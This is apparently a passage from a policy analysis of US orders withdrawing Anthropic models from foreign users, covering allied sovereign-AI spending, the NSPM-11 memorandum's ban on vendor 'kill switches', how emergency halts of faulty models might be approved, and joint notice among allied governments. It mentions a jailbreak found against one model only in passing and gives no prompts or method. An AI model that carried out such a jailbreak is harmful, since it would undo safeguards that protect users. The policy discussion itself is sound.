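The June order treated allies like everyone else outside the United States. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands called for Europe to have its own AI. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that prominent figures in countries including Britain and Canada described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure.

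Some governments had started spending on alternatives before the order. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* notes that Britain announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit in April. On 3 June the European Commission proposed a law intended to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). Until then, European hospitals that want the best models will mostly have to rely on American ones and keep a fallback.

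### The American rule against off switches

A week before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had told national security agencies to protect themselves from the same kind of dependence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. Agencies should end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarizes the requirement as no "kill switches". Just Security points out that the government then made Anthropic do to allies what the memorandum forbids companies to do to the United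 States.

The memorandum complicates a halt. An order from the Commerce Department would presumably count as federal approval, but the Pentagon might not have agreed to lose the model. An order from California would not carry federal approval, so if it covered Heron 2's military users, Tarn might have to choose between disobeying the state and risking its defence contracts. A developer that found a dangerous fault at 5am might also have to reach a defence official before shutting the model down.

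A halt law could name the official who gives approval for military systems, and defence contracts could allow an immediate stop in agreed emergencies. The memorandum also directs agencies to bring in models from several companies, which would give them a fallback. Exempting the military would be simpler, but it would leave a faulty model running where its errors could kill people. Officials would have to weigh that risk against the danger of removing the model during an operation.

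### Warning other governments

President Emmanuel Macron of France warned against "non-cooperation between democracies" on AI at the G7 summit in June, according to The Executive Brief's *Trump orders Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 offline*. One way for governments to cooperate is to recognize each other's safety reviews, as Rasser proposes. If Britain's AI Security Institute had reproduced Amazon's jailbreak, for example, the Commerce Department could have used the institute's results. Governments could also recognize each other's vetting of customers, so that a hospital vetted in London could keep using a restricted American model without a second check in Washington. However, each government would then be exposed to the other's mistakes.

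Joint notice would be easier to arrange. The government issuing an order would send its evidence, at the same time or a few hours earlier, to allied governments, which would warn their own hospitals and utilities. Each country could then decide what to do on its own territory, as in aviation. The jailbreak is more likely to leak with each extra recipient, so the first message might describe the danger but leave out the prompts.

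NSPM-11 goes a small way towards this. It directs the State Department to plan how to share findings about threatening foreign AI with allies, but the plan doesn't cover orders against American models. Sharing would be especially useful for a model like K3.1 Pro, because copies of its weights may be on download sites in many countries, and each government can order removals only from sites within its reach.
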